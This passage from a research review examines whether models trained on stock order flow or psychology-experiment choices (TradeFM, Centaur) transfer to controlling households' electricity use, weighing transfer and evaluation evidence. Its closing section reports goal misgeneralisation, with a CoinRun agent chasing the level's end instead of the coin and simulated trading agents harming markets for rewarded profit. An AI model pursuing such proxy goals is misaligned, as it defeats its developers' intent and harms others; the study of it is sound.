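P depends heavily on a firm's position in its market. In a simplified model with two firms that offer perfect substitutes, Hardt and colleagues find that competition reduces each firm's power to zero. A monopoly can have significant power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Firms that collude can together match a monopoly's power. Power also shrinks as people's alternatives improve.

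Moving a trading model from a small firm to a power company with no competitors could make it far more influential without changing any of its weights. If the model then changes how people behave, this may be due more to the company's monopoly than to anything the model learned from traders.

### What people's behaviour doesn't reveal

A controller may also need information about what people want, for example if its operators want it to serve households rather than just reduce the evening peak. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer a person's goals from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that actions alone aren't enough to identify those goals, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

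Behaviour can be split into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and accounts for all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

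Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably show what they want. A trader who wants profit and usually chooses well can place exactly the same orders as one who wants losses and usually chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the signs of the reward (what the trader wants) and the planner (how the trader chooses). Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.

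Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, so their result depends on using a reasonable programming language. They also argue for the conjecture that any sensible account of human wants and mistakes is more complex than the absurd ones. Yet people can judge one another's goals, often with similar results. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be enough to infer people's goals.

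Trades made under constraints, such as the month-end sales described earlier, also make motives harder to infer. A fund manager who sells then may expect the price to fall, or may prefer to keep the shares but have to follow a rule, and the order looks the same in both cases. A model can predict the sales from their timing without identifying the reason for them, but a controller would need that reason to change the fund's behaviour.

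The same mistake could do more harm with households. A family that turns off its heating when the price doubles may be comfortable without it or unable to pay for it. A program that treated every reduction in use as a free choice would record both cases as successes.

This argument shows that we can't infer a goal that is good for people from order flow without further assumptions. It doesn't rule out a controller whose operators give it a goal directly. To flatten the evening peak in electricity demand, for example, a program needs to predict how households respond to prices, but it doesn't need a model of what they want.

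### The case for imitation

There is also a serious argument that prediction can lead to general purposeful behaviour. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, points out that people learn much of what they do by absorbing patterns from others. A child, for example, learns to take turns without maximising an explicit reward. An agent that can find the rule behind such a pattern can apply it in situations it has never met.

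Ortega's agent is a mathematical ideal. It considers every program in a very broad class that could generate a complete record of actions and observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. It acts by sampling from its prediction of its next action. To avoid the delusion described earlier, it updates the weights only from the world's responses, not from its own actions.

The agent learns from a stream of questions and answers. For each question, a hidden coin toss determines whether the agent sees the answer or has to supply it. The agent can't tell in advance which will happen, so it prepares the same answer either way, and it learns from the answers it sees how to act when it has to supply one.

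Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's answers and those the world would have given is finite. If every question has one right answer, the expected number of mistakes is at most r × C. With a fair coin, r is 1. C depends on the length of the program that describes the world. For a 1,000-bit program, C would be 1,000 × ln 2, so the agent would make at most about 693 mistakes on average, even if the questions never stopped.

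The questions can describe any computable task, including controlling a system within safety limits, following a set of rules or writing a program to a specification. An agent that saw good answers to all these questions would learn to answer them well itself, without a reward. If this is right, a system can become a general controller by imitation, and the difference between prediction and control does not prevent this in principle.

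But the theorem needs very broad data. In Ortega's construction, every question returns infinitely often and the world keeps providing answers. The coin toss must not depend on the answer, and the agent must have no information about how it will land. No computer can run the ideal agent, and a computable version can only succeed on a restricted class of worlds. Ortega also says that the results don't guarantee the highest reward or safety, because they compare the agent's actions with a target and don't assess the consequences of those actions.

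Market data are much narrower than this. Order flow essentially shows only how traders respond to the current state of the market, through a few kinds of action such as buying, selling and cancelling. It contains no instructions and no examples of anyone setting a tariff or assigning a hospital bed. A model that imitated this record perfectly would behave like the traders in it, including those who sell because a rule forces them to.

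The coin-toss condition is also hard to meet in a market. Suppose a firm lets its model trade on calm days and hands control to people in a crisis. The human decisions the model learns from then come mostly from crises, but it has to act mostly in calm markets. Ortega calls this kind of failure selection bias. The model's inputs might also show whether it or someone else is trading, for example by including the firm's current holdings. What it learned from others' decisions might then not carry over to its own.

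A model trained on text, code and records of many kinds of work comes much closer to the breadth the argument requires, and order flow could be one small part of its training data. A trading model could learn tariff-setting by imitation only if the power company supplied many examples of tariffs set well under different conditions.

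## Experiments with models trained on market data

Researchers at J.P. Morgan and elsewhere have trained large models on order flow and then tested them on countries, shares and cryptocurrencies left out of some or all of the training. Others have applied general forecasting models to finance. Both kinds of experiment measure how much of a model's skill carries over to a new domain, although the domains are much more alike than shares and household electricity.

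### How TradeFM reads an order

Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues at J.P. Morgan published TradeFM, a model with 524 million parameters (weights), in February 2026. They trained it on 10.7 billion tokens of order flow from more than 9,000 US shares. Each token is a whole number that stands for one order or cancellation, and the model learns to predict the next token.

Each token encodes five facts about an event: whether it adds or cancels an order, whether the order buys or sells, how far the order's price is from the midpoint, the order's size, and the time since the previous event. The first two have two possible values each, and the developers divided each of the other three into 16 bins, which gives 2 × 2 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 16,384 possible tokens.

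Take the invented order to sell 750 Apple shares at $182.50. It arrives eight seconds after the previous event, which puts it in time bin 11. Its price is two cents, or 0.011%, above the midpoint, which is price bin 7, and 750 shares fall in size bin 7. Adding an order counts as 0 and selling as 1. The token is

0 × 8,192 + 1 × 4,096 + 7 × 256 + 7 × 16 + 11 = 6,011

The multipliers work like place values in an ordinary number, so each combination of bins has its own token. The model also receives context on how heavily the share trades, how far its price has moved since the market opened, and whether the sequence covers the whole market or a single participant.

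Measuring the price gap as a percentage lets one model handle thousands of shares, because two cents is 0.011% of Apple's price but 2% of the price of a $1 share. For a similar reason, the model uses the logarithm of an order's size. These scale-free features reduce the divergence between shares that appears in the bound on target error. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues also found that the features had almost the same distribution in February 2025 as a year earlier, whereas raw prices had drifted.

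Some of the model's ability to transfer therefore comes from its developers, who knew that percentages are comparable across shares and built this into the inputs.

The training data also include sequences of orders from single participants, with about 1.6 tokens of whole-market data for each token of participant data. Training on these sequences is the closest TradeFM comes to learning how an individual trader behaves. In single-participant mode, the model generated orders whose sizes and timing varied less, as the developers expected. This test measured how much the output varied, not whether the model can predict what a particular trader will do.

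### A US model on Japanese and Chinese orders

Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues tested the model in the United States by running the orders it generated through a simulated exchange and comparing the resulting price changes with real ones from the nine months after the training period. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Over ten-second intervals, the distance was 0.013 for TradeFM, 0.039 for a Hawkes model and 0.376 for zero-intelligence orders. The Hawkes model did slightly better on the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

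They then ran TradeFM, with no further training, on a month of orders for 2,932 Japanese and 4,926 Chinese securities. The rules there differ from those in the United States. Japan uses batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders and matches them together, and China limits daily price moves to 10% in either direction. Spreads are also several times wider.

The measure this time was perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity was higher in the two Asian markets, but the distributions overlapped considerably with the American one. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues show this in a chart but give no number for the loss in performance, which they call "moderate" in the main text and "minimal" in an appendix.

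Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because Chinese order flow may be less predictable than American order flow, in which case even a perfect forecaster would have a higher perplexity in China. A model of the same design trained on Chinese orders would provide a fair comparison, but the paper doesn't include one. The overlap suggests that some of what TradeFM learned holds under different exchange rules, but it doesn't show how much better a model trained on Chinese orders would have performed.

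### Simulated markets with a known best forecast

*What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, published in October 2026 and also from J.P. Morgan, used simulated markets with known rules because nobody knows the lowest penalty a forecaster could achieve in a real market.

Suppose that 60% of orders are purchases in half of all simulated markets, and 40% are in the other half. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of market this is sees three purchases in a row. The odds in favour of the first kind are then 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. The best possible forecast that the next order is a purchase is 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4 = 0.55. A forecaster who knew the market was of the first kind would say 0.60, and the difference is unavoidable when the kind of market has to be inferred from the orders.

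In the simplest simulator, the researcher could calculate this ideal forecast exactly. After 512 orders and cancellations, the trained model's average penalty was within 0.0004 nats of the ideal, a gap that could be due to chance. (Nats are the units of a penalty calculated with natural logarithms.) The other three simulators were too complicated for this calculation, so the researcher compared the model with a forecaster that knows the simulator's hidden settings. The model came within 0.003 to 0.011 nats of that forecaster. A simpler model that looked only at the last few tokens was about 0.2 nats worse than the trained model.

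One simulator contains four types of trader. Momentum traders follow recent price moves, mean reverters bet against them, market makers keep offers open to both buy and sell, and noise traders act at random. The model receives the orders but not who placed them. To test whether the model had inferred the mix of traders, the researcher froze its weights and fitted a linear regression to predict the true share of each type from its internal activity.

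| Source of the estimate | R² for the share of momentum traders | R² for the share of market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 22 hand-made statistics of the same orders | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Untrained network of the same design | 0.42 | 0.81 |

R² is the fraction of the variation that an estimate explains. Market makers narrow the spread, so simple statistics already reveal most of their share, which makes the 0.97 less impressive. The training made a large difference for momentum trading, which is harder to detect.

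This is good evidence that predicting orders can lead a model to represent who is trading. But the "traders" are short programs, and the regression recovers their proportions, not beliefs or wishes. The researcher also didn't test whether the model uses this information, although it would be hard to forecast so well without it. When the researcher applied the same regression to real orders, the estimated mix changed over the trading day. There is no record of the true mix to check this against, and the paper describes the result as an interpretation, not a validated measurement.

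### Variety mattered more than volume

*What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* also varied the number of market regimes in the training data while keeping the total at 400 million tokens. A regime is one setting of the simulator's hidden numbers, such as how strongly each order triggers more orders. The researcher then tested every model on regimes absent from its training data.

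A model trained on a single regime had an average penalty of 3.57 nats, while the lowest possible was about 1.34. The penalty fell steadily as the number of regimes rose, and at 256 regimes it was almost no higher than the minimum. These penalties mean that the single-regime model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 3%, while the 256-regime model gave it about 26%.

The first of these results is worse than assigning equal probability to every possible value. The study splits each order into four tokens, for its type, price, size and time, which have 6, 22, 8 and 16 possible values respectively. Equal probabilities would produce an average penalty of 2.43 nats. The single-regime model had learned to assign high probabilities to patterns that didn't hold elsewhere.

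Making the models larger hardly helped. A model with 150,000 parameters came within 0.004 nats of the floor, and models between 0.8 million and 31.5 million parameters were indistinguishable. Real markets are probably more complicated, so larger models may have more to learn there. The experiment on variety also used only one family of simulators.

Transfer between simulator families was uneven. A model trained only on the market with four trader types had a penalty of 3.16 nats on the simplest simulator, where 1.34 was achievable. Both simulators use the same kinds of order, tokens and matching rules, so this is a much smaller change of domain than switching to electricity meters. A model trained on a mixture of the families did almost as well on each family as a model trained only on that family.

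This makes the size of a vendor's dataset a poor guide for the power company. Ten years of orders might contain billions of tokens but cover only a few kinds of market conditions.

The paper also compares a model first trained on simulated orders with one trained only on real orders. The researcher fine-tuned the first model on real orders for Amazon and Microsoft from a single day in 2012 and tested it on three other shares. With 5% of the real data, its penalty was 1.140 nats, against 1.275 for the model trained only on real orders. With 80% of the data, the figures were 1.062 and 1.115. The advantage from earlier training shrank from 0.134 to 0.053 nats as the amount of real data increased.

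### From bitcoin to other coins

In *Fine-Tuning an Order-Flow Foundation Model for Sub-Second Forecasting*, Shabashev (2026) tested transfer between assets with a 300-million-parameter model built on the same kind of tokens as TradeFM. The model first learned to predict the next order from about two weeks of cryptocurrency trading. Shabashev then fine-tuned it on two days of data to forecast bitcoin's price over periods of 0.2 to 30 seconds, adjusting a small set of added weights.

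Over half a second, the correlation between the forecast and the actual price change was 0.45. Gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.37 with hand-made features. A smaller network that skipped the first stage of training reached 0.20, and a full-sized one without that stage did no better than chance over one second. Training the model to predict orders therefore improved its price forecasts. The advantage disappeared over periods longer than a few seconds.

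Shabashev next applied the bitcoin model unchanged to two other coins, ether and solana. The correlations were between 0.26 and 0.33 for ether and between 0.13 and 0.32 for solana, about 40% weaker than for bitcoin. They were still well above those of a simple forecast based on the balance of buy and sell orders, which were at most 0.14 for ether and 0.05 for solana.

"Zero-shot" overstates the result, because both coins were among the 73 order streams in the first stage of training and only the fine-tuning was specific to bitcoin. Shabashev also didn't fine-tune a separate model for each coin, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy was lost in the transfer.

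These price changes are smaller than the cost of trading on them, which Shabashev puts at about 0.02% each way. He suggests using the forecasts to time orders that a firm already plans to place. The pattern that transferred covers only the next second of an order queue, and is unlikely to help much in predicting when a household will run its washing machine.

### General forecasting models in finance

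If forecasting skill were mostly independent of subject, a model trained on weather, sales and traffic should also forecast share prices well. Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM are general time-series models of this kind. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested such models on 34 years of daily excess returns (returns above the risk-free interest rate) from 94 countries and regions.

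With five days of past returns as input, the large version of Chronos had squared errors 47% higher than those from forecasting a return of zero every day. With 512 days, its errors were 1.4% higher. The errors of CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting trained on financial data, were within 0.25% of the zero forecast's at every input length.

A forecast with large errors can still rank shares correctly, so Rahimikia and colleagues also simulated a portfolio that bought the tenth of US shares with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by its volatility. These results use 512 days of input and exclude trading costs.

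| Model | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on financial data | Close to zero | No more than 0.07 |
| Chronos design, trained from scratch on financial data | 36.8% | 5.42 |

Zero-shot Chronos had some useful skill on financial data, but fine-tuning removed nearly all of it. Training the same architecture from scratch worked much better than fine-tuning, which looks like negative transfer. The comparison isn't exact, because the fine-tuned model was large and the model trained from scratch was small.

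More varied training data helped here too. A small version of TimesFM, trained from scratch on global returns and company characteristics, reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, higher than CatBoost's. Adding artificial series instead of company characteristics produced similar gains. Rahimikia and colleagues conclude that the size and variety of the data mattered, not just their financial content.

Other results are more favourable to general models. Rahimikia and colleagues found that a few other zero-shot models ranked shares considerably better than Chronos, and one came close to CatBoost, though none did so consistently. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026) compared general models with neural networks trained separately on each of five large US shares. They calculated each share's returns in two ways, making ten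 tasks, and the general models did best on eight.

The general models may have done better because the local networks had so little data. A general model starts with reasonable defaults, while a large network trained on one share can easily fit noise. As Noguer i Alonso and Franklin point out, doing better under these conditions doesn't show that a model has learned anything specific to finance. The improvements were also tiny. Only two were statistically significant against a forecast of no change, one for Amazon and one for Google.

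Models trained only on financial data can cover a wide range of markets. In *FinCast*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 billion data points on shares, currencies, cryptocurrencies and futures. They report average forecasting errors 20% lower than those of earlier methods in zero-shot tests, and 23% lower than those of models trained for the particular task. This is evidence that one model can work across finance, which is a much narrower claim than that it could work in any domain.

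### Why old prices can't teach an agent its own effect

Developers can train a trading agent on a replay of old prices. The agent chooses an order, and the program calculates the profit from the next recorded price. That price is the same whether the agent buys ten million shares or none, so the agent can't learn how its orders would move the price in a real market.

Suppose the record shows a price of $100.00 and, a minute later, $100.10. In a replay, an agent that buys 10,000 shares at the first price and sells them at the second makes a profit of $1,000. On the real exchange, sellers might have offered only 2,000 shares at $100.00, another 3,000 at $100.05 and the next 5,000 at $100.20. The agent would have paid $100.115 on average. If it then sold at $100.10, it would have lost $150, and its sale would probably have pushed the price lower.

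Training makes this worse because profit in the replay grows in proportion to order size, so the agent learns to place larger orders, for which the replay is least accurate. Developers can subtract an estimated cost from each trade, but the agent then learns their estimate rather than the real cost. A firm's records of its own live trades do contain real price effects, but unless the firm varied some orders at random, these are mixed with the effects of whatever prompted the trades.

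A simulator offers another way, since it can respond to the agent's actions. In the simulated exchange built for TradeFM, each order changes the order book, and the model uses the new state to make its next prediction. When Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues added artificial sell orders at ten times the normal rate for one sample share, the predicted price fell, and it rose when they added buy orders. The price moved in the right direction, but they didn't compare the size of the move with a real event. Some of the move may also come from the matching rules, because a wave of sales uses up the best offers to buy regardless of what the model has learned.

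Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate simulator either. On the market with four trader types, the model in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* came within about 0.01 nats of the best possible forecast. When it generated thousands of orders in a row, each responding to the last, its spreads differed from the true ones by an average of 4.9 ticks (a tick is the smallest price step). Small errors built up through the feedback between the model and the order book. The study didn't test how the model responds to an outside trader's orders. Shabashev found a related problem in the cryptocurrency model, which occasionally generated long runs of orders on one side that pushed the price much too far. Versions that predicted better had this problem about as often.

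Price impact is only one reason why historical tests make a trading model look better than it is. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of public research up to August 2026, lists others, including delays, borrowing costs, the use of information that wasn't available at the time, and competitors who adopt the same signal. Zhu and Cai found few audited records of live trading with real money, and no public evidence that any general type of AI system makes lasting profits after costs, in different market conditions and at a stated scale. Private firms may have better results that they don't publish.

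Trading costs alone can reverse a test's conclusion. When Rahimikia and colleagues included these costs, Sharpe ratios fell steeply, and at a cost of 0.4% every version in their cost comparison had a negative ratio.

The power company would have the same problem if it tested tariff programs on last year's meter readings. The recorded electricity use would stay the same whatever a program charged, so the one with the highest prices would appear to earn the most.

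### Tests outside finance

TradeFM, the simulated order-book models, the cryptocurrency model and FinCast were tested only on market data. All the transfer measured was between markets or between assets within a market. None of the experiments involved household meters, road traffic or hospital admissions, so they do not test the main hypothesis.

The closest evidence on household electricity comes from general forecasting models. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on artificial waves and on two years of daily electricity use in one home. The models did best on simple repeating waves, which resemble some of the series in their training data. They did worse on irregular waves and struggled with the household data. Karaouli and colleagues conclude that zero-shot skill, meaning skill at forecasting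 a new series without further training, depends heavily on the domains in a model's training data.

The evidence for this is limited, because the errors for the waves and for the home are on different scales, and one family's daily use may simply be hard to predict. A stronger test compared two models on the same home. TimesFM, which has about 500 million parameters, had an average error of 4.49 after fine-tuning, while a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained only on that home, had an error of 4.28.

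But in the zero-shot tests with the same lengths of history and forecast, another general model, TiReX, had an error of 3.78. If the test periods were comparable, broad training did help TiReX with household electricity, even without fine-tuning. Karaouli and colleagues don't discuss this result, which doesn't fit well with their preference for small dedicated models.

TradeFM would start from a worse position than any of these general models because it has trained only on orders and cancellations. Two years of daily readings from one home would give it only about 730 numbers for learning patterns of electricity use.

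## Experiments with models trained on human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model trained on psychologists' records of many kinds of human behaviour, such as how people gamble, remember lists and sort objects into groups. Order flow records only one kind, so Centaur is a better test than a model trained on order flow alone of whether patterns in behaviour carry over from one situation to another.

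### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

Binz and colleagues gathered data from 160 psychology experiments and rewrote the experiments by hand in ordinary English. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and what the person saw and chose. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines without knowing how much each one pays.

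Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on a very large amount of text. They left its weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which they trained on Psych-101. Like TradeFM, Centaur learned by predicting the next token, but only the tokens that stood for people's choices counted towards the penalty.

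They then compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task. The table shows the average penalty in four tests, where lower is better. Pure guessing gives 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
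| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its penalty of 0.44 means it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, against 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better than them in all but one experiment. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that this kind of test disadvantages the specialised models, because psychologists normally fit them to each person separately.

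The new story was about magic carpets, whereas Psych-101 includes the same task with spaceships that travel to other planets in search of treasure. Centaur outperformed the specialised model by about as much as it had in familiar experiments, so it had not simply memorised facts about spaceships.

The test with three slot machines is less impressive than it looks. Psych-101 contains experiments with two machines and with more than three, so the new task falls between familiar ones. The specialised model's score of 0.98 is close to what guessing would give, but Binz and colleagues had fitted it to an experiment with two machines. A model fitted to people playing three machines might have done much better.

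Logical reasoning differed most from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had excluded all such problems, but fine-tuning still improved the predictions. Centaur also predicted people well in six other kinds of experiment absent from its training, including moral decisions and economic games. This is fairly good evidence that some regularities in human choice hold across situations, at least within psychology experiments.

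### Predicting one choice or generating a hundred

In all of these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices. Generating behaviour is harder because the model must base each choice on its own earlier choices and their results, with no real person's choices to correct its errors.

A model can predict an adaptable person's choices well without being able to adapt. Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The left machine pays more often until round 50, when the payout rates swap. The person starts on the left machine, notices the change after a few rounds, and plays the right machine from then on. A model that always gives a 0.95 probability that the person will repeat their last choice is right in 98 of 99 predictions, with an average penalty of 0.08. If the same model plays by itself, it changes machines about once every 20 rounds,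 whatever they pay.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur both ways on a task like this. It predicted choices better than Llama did, although a simple learning program, rather than people, had made those choices. When Centaur played by itself, it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own play was closer to the expected pattern.

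In another slot-machine task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues reported that Centaur's own choices didn't show this effect, even though the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in their simulations of the same task, Centaur explored about as much as people did and scored 54.1 on average, close to the human average of 52.8. The teams used different measures, and a model can match people's average score without exploring at the same moments, but the two findings on exploration are still hard to reconcile.

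Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's fine-tuning data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, working out the rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur sorted cards by itself, it made many more errors than people do, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. This is only one task, but it shows that Centaur's success on new experiments isn't reliable.

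A power company might need a model to forecast tomorrow's electricity use, starting from today's real meter readings. It might also need to plan a winter of tariffs, for which the model would have to generate households' responses day after day. Centaur's scores for predicting single choices are weak evidence of how well it would generate those responses.

### Which parts of the transcript matter

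A model could also predict a person's choices well mostly by continuing patterns in their earlier choices, making little use of the task itself. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) raises the possibility that Centaur does this.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) looked for this on the four tasks where Centaur had performed best. When they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time, Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still did better than the specialised models on two of the four. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

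The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. In the rest of the transcript, the participant often chose something other than J, so a good forecaster had reason to ignore the instruction.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more detailed test on smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of a model's improvement over guessing remained after they removed part of the transcript. For example, if guessing gives a penalty of 0.69 and the full transcript gives 0.44, the improvement is 0.25. If removing the instructions raises the penalty to 0.48, the remaining improvement is 0.21, or 84% of the original.

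Without the instructions, the average score across 27 experiments was also 84%. Oh and Gobet then replaced what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points". The models scored −12%, which is worse than guessing, and −26% when only the choices were left. So the instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models depended on what happened in the experiment. Some of the drop may simply be because transcripts full of vague phrases are unlike anything in the training data.

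A model can use the right information and still behave unlike a person. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report by O'Grady (2025), gives two of Bowers's examples: Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually recall about seven, and could be prompted to respond within a millisecond. A model like this could mislead the power company about a tariff with 24 hourly prices, because it might simulate households that remember them all.

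### Completing a story about an experiment

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*. They argue that Centaur reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, but never takes part in an experiment itself.

Orr and colleagues imagine a demon that can compare complete descriptions of any two tasks, including the procedure the agent follows. The 160 experiments form 12,720 pairs, and the demon would judge the two tasks in every pair to be identical, because Centaur always reads a series of tokens and produces the next one. They conclude that Centaur has a single skill rather than a general one.

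This conclusion depends on their definition of a task. If the agent's procedure is part of the task, a model that predicts tokens can never be general, however many kinds of behaviour it predicts correctly. Orr and colleagues accept that such models may get better at predicting some patterns of behaviour. That may be enough for a forecast. If Centaur could correctly continue a story about a household whose electricity price has just doubled, the company would have a useful prediction, but another program or a person would still have to choose the price.

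They also argue that, in practice, the model can learn only about behaviour that can be conveyed in text. In an earlier paper, *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr and colleagues observe that the original participants may have seen pictures or worked under time pressure, while Centaur received written descriptions. Binz and colleagues had not tested whether people given the written versions would behave in the same way. The problem would be worse in a cold flat, where much of what drives people's choices is never written down.

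*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply from Binz's group. This later paper uses a larger dataset, Psych-201, which covers 208,021 people and about 25.9 million responses. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people consistently better than its base model, with an average effect size of 0.28 (the difference in penalties divided by their typical spread), which is usually considered small. This supports the claim that fine-tuning on choices helps with new tasks. It doesn't answer Namazova and colleagues, because the test again used people's real histories, nor does it address the argument about stories.

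### How programmers read code

In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) applied Centaur to a subject much further from its training data. They used nine published studies in which programmers read short pieces of code and then did tasks such as working out what the code would print or rating how readable it was.

Centaur's average penalty was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama. Centaur did significantly better in seven of the nine studies, but the overall effect size was only 0.17. Llama did slightly better in one study, which used small code patterns that people often misread. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that these patterns may involve kinds of thinking that are rare in Centaur's training data.

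They also removed parts of the transcripts to find out where Centaur's advantage came from. Without the programmers' earlier answers, the effect size rose to 0.43, which suggests that Llama had depended on those answers more than Centaur had. Without the code, it fell to 0.13, so some of Centaur's advantage came from making better use of the code. Centaur kept a large lead even with all the information removed, probably because it had learned in training that participants often answer with a single character.

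This transfer from simple laboratory tasks to skilled work is real but small, and Llama supplied the ability to read code. Lehmen and colleagues compared Centaur only with Llama. Comparing it with a model trained on programmers' answers would have shown how much accuracy one gives up by using a general model of behaviour.

### What the language model already knew

Llama was a strong predictor of human choices even before fine-tuning. With new people in familiar experiments, its penalty was 0.58, nearly as low as the 0.56 of specialised models fitted to those experiments. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's penalty to 0.44.

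Oh and Gobet separated the effects of fine-tuning and model size more clearly by fine-tuning fourteen language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. In familiar experiments, fine-tuning mattered about ten times as much as size. It reduced the penalty of a 600-million-parameter model from 0.731 to 0.528, and the penalty of a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model was only slightly lower, at 0.509.

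The results on 18 new experiments were very different. The same 14-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning had a penalty of 0.869, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models did better. In an unfamiliar situation, a large language model with no special training on human choices usually predicted people better than a smaller one trained on ten million human choices.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave general language models a description of how the spaceship task works, without training them on it. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, though this was only one task. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that language models generally predicted people's behaviour better before developers turned them into assistants. Much of what these models capture about human behaviour therefore seems to come from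 ordinary text.

Training an untrained network on Psych-101 alone would settle how much of Centaur's performance comes from its earlier training on text. Binz and colleagues suggest this as future work. Until someone does it, we can't tell from Centaur's results how far a record of choices would take a model trained on nothing else.

### Order flow without a language model

A model trained only on order flow is in that position. The magic-carpet test was possible because Llama had already learned what carpets, spaceships and treasure were, and because English could describe both versions of the task. Centaur could likewise take a description of a tariff as input, but TradeFM's tokens stand only for orders and cancellations.

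Order flow is also narrow because it resembles one experiment with a huge number of participants, and more data may not fix this. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of transcripts but kept the same 160 experiments, the improvement for their largest model shrank from 0.016 to 0.008. They didn't vary the number of experiments, but they expect variety to matter more, as it did in the simulated markets.

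Psychology experiments also provide data on the effects of interventions, which matter for control, because researchers decide what each person sees and then record the response. Order flow mostly lacks this information. A model trained on experiments could therefore learn something about how people respond when somebody changes their situation, although playing an experimenter's slot machine is very different from responding to an electricity bill.

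The company might learn little about individual customers even from Centaur. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality and education to the transcripts in their 2026 tests, the language models' predictions of individual choices hardly changed.

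## Experiments on agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal

Researchers can score Centaur by comparing its predictions of people's choices with the choices people actually make. Such scores don't measure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that chooses its own actions may remain competent in a new setting but pursue an aim its developers didn't intend. The clearest evidence of this comes from mazes and simple video games. A related problem occurs in simulated markets, where agents pursue exactly the profit their developers rewarded but harm the market as a whole.

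### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which a player crosses obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

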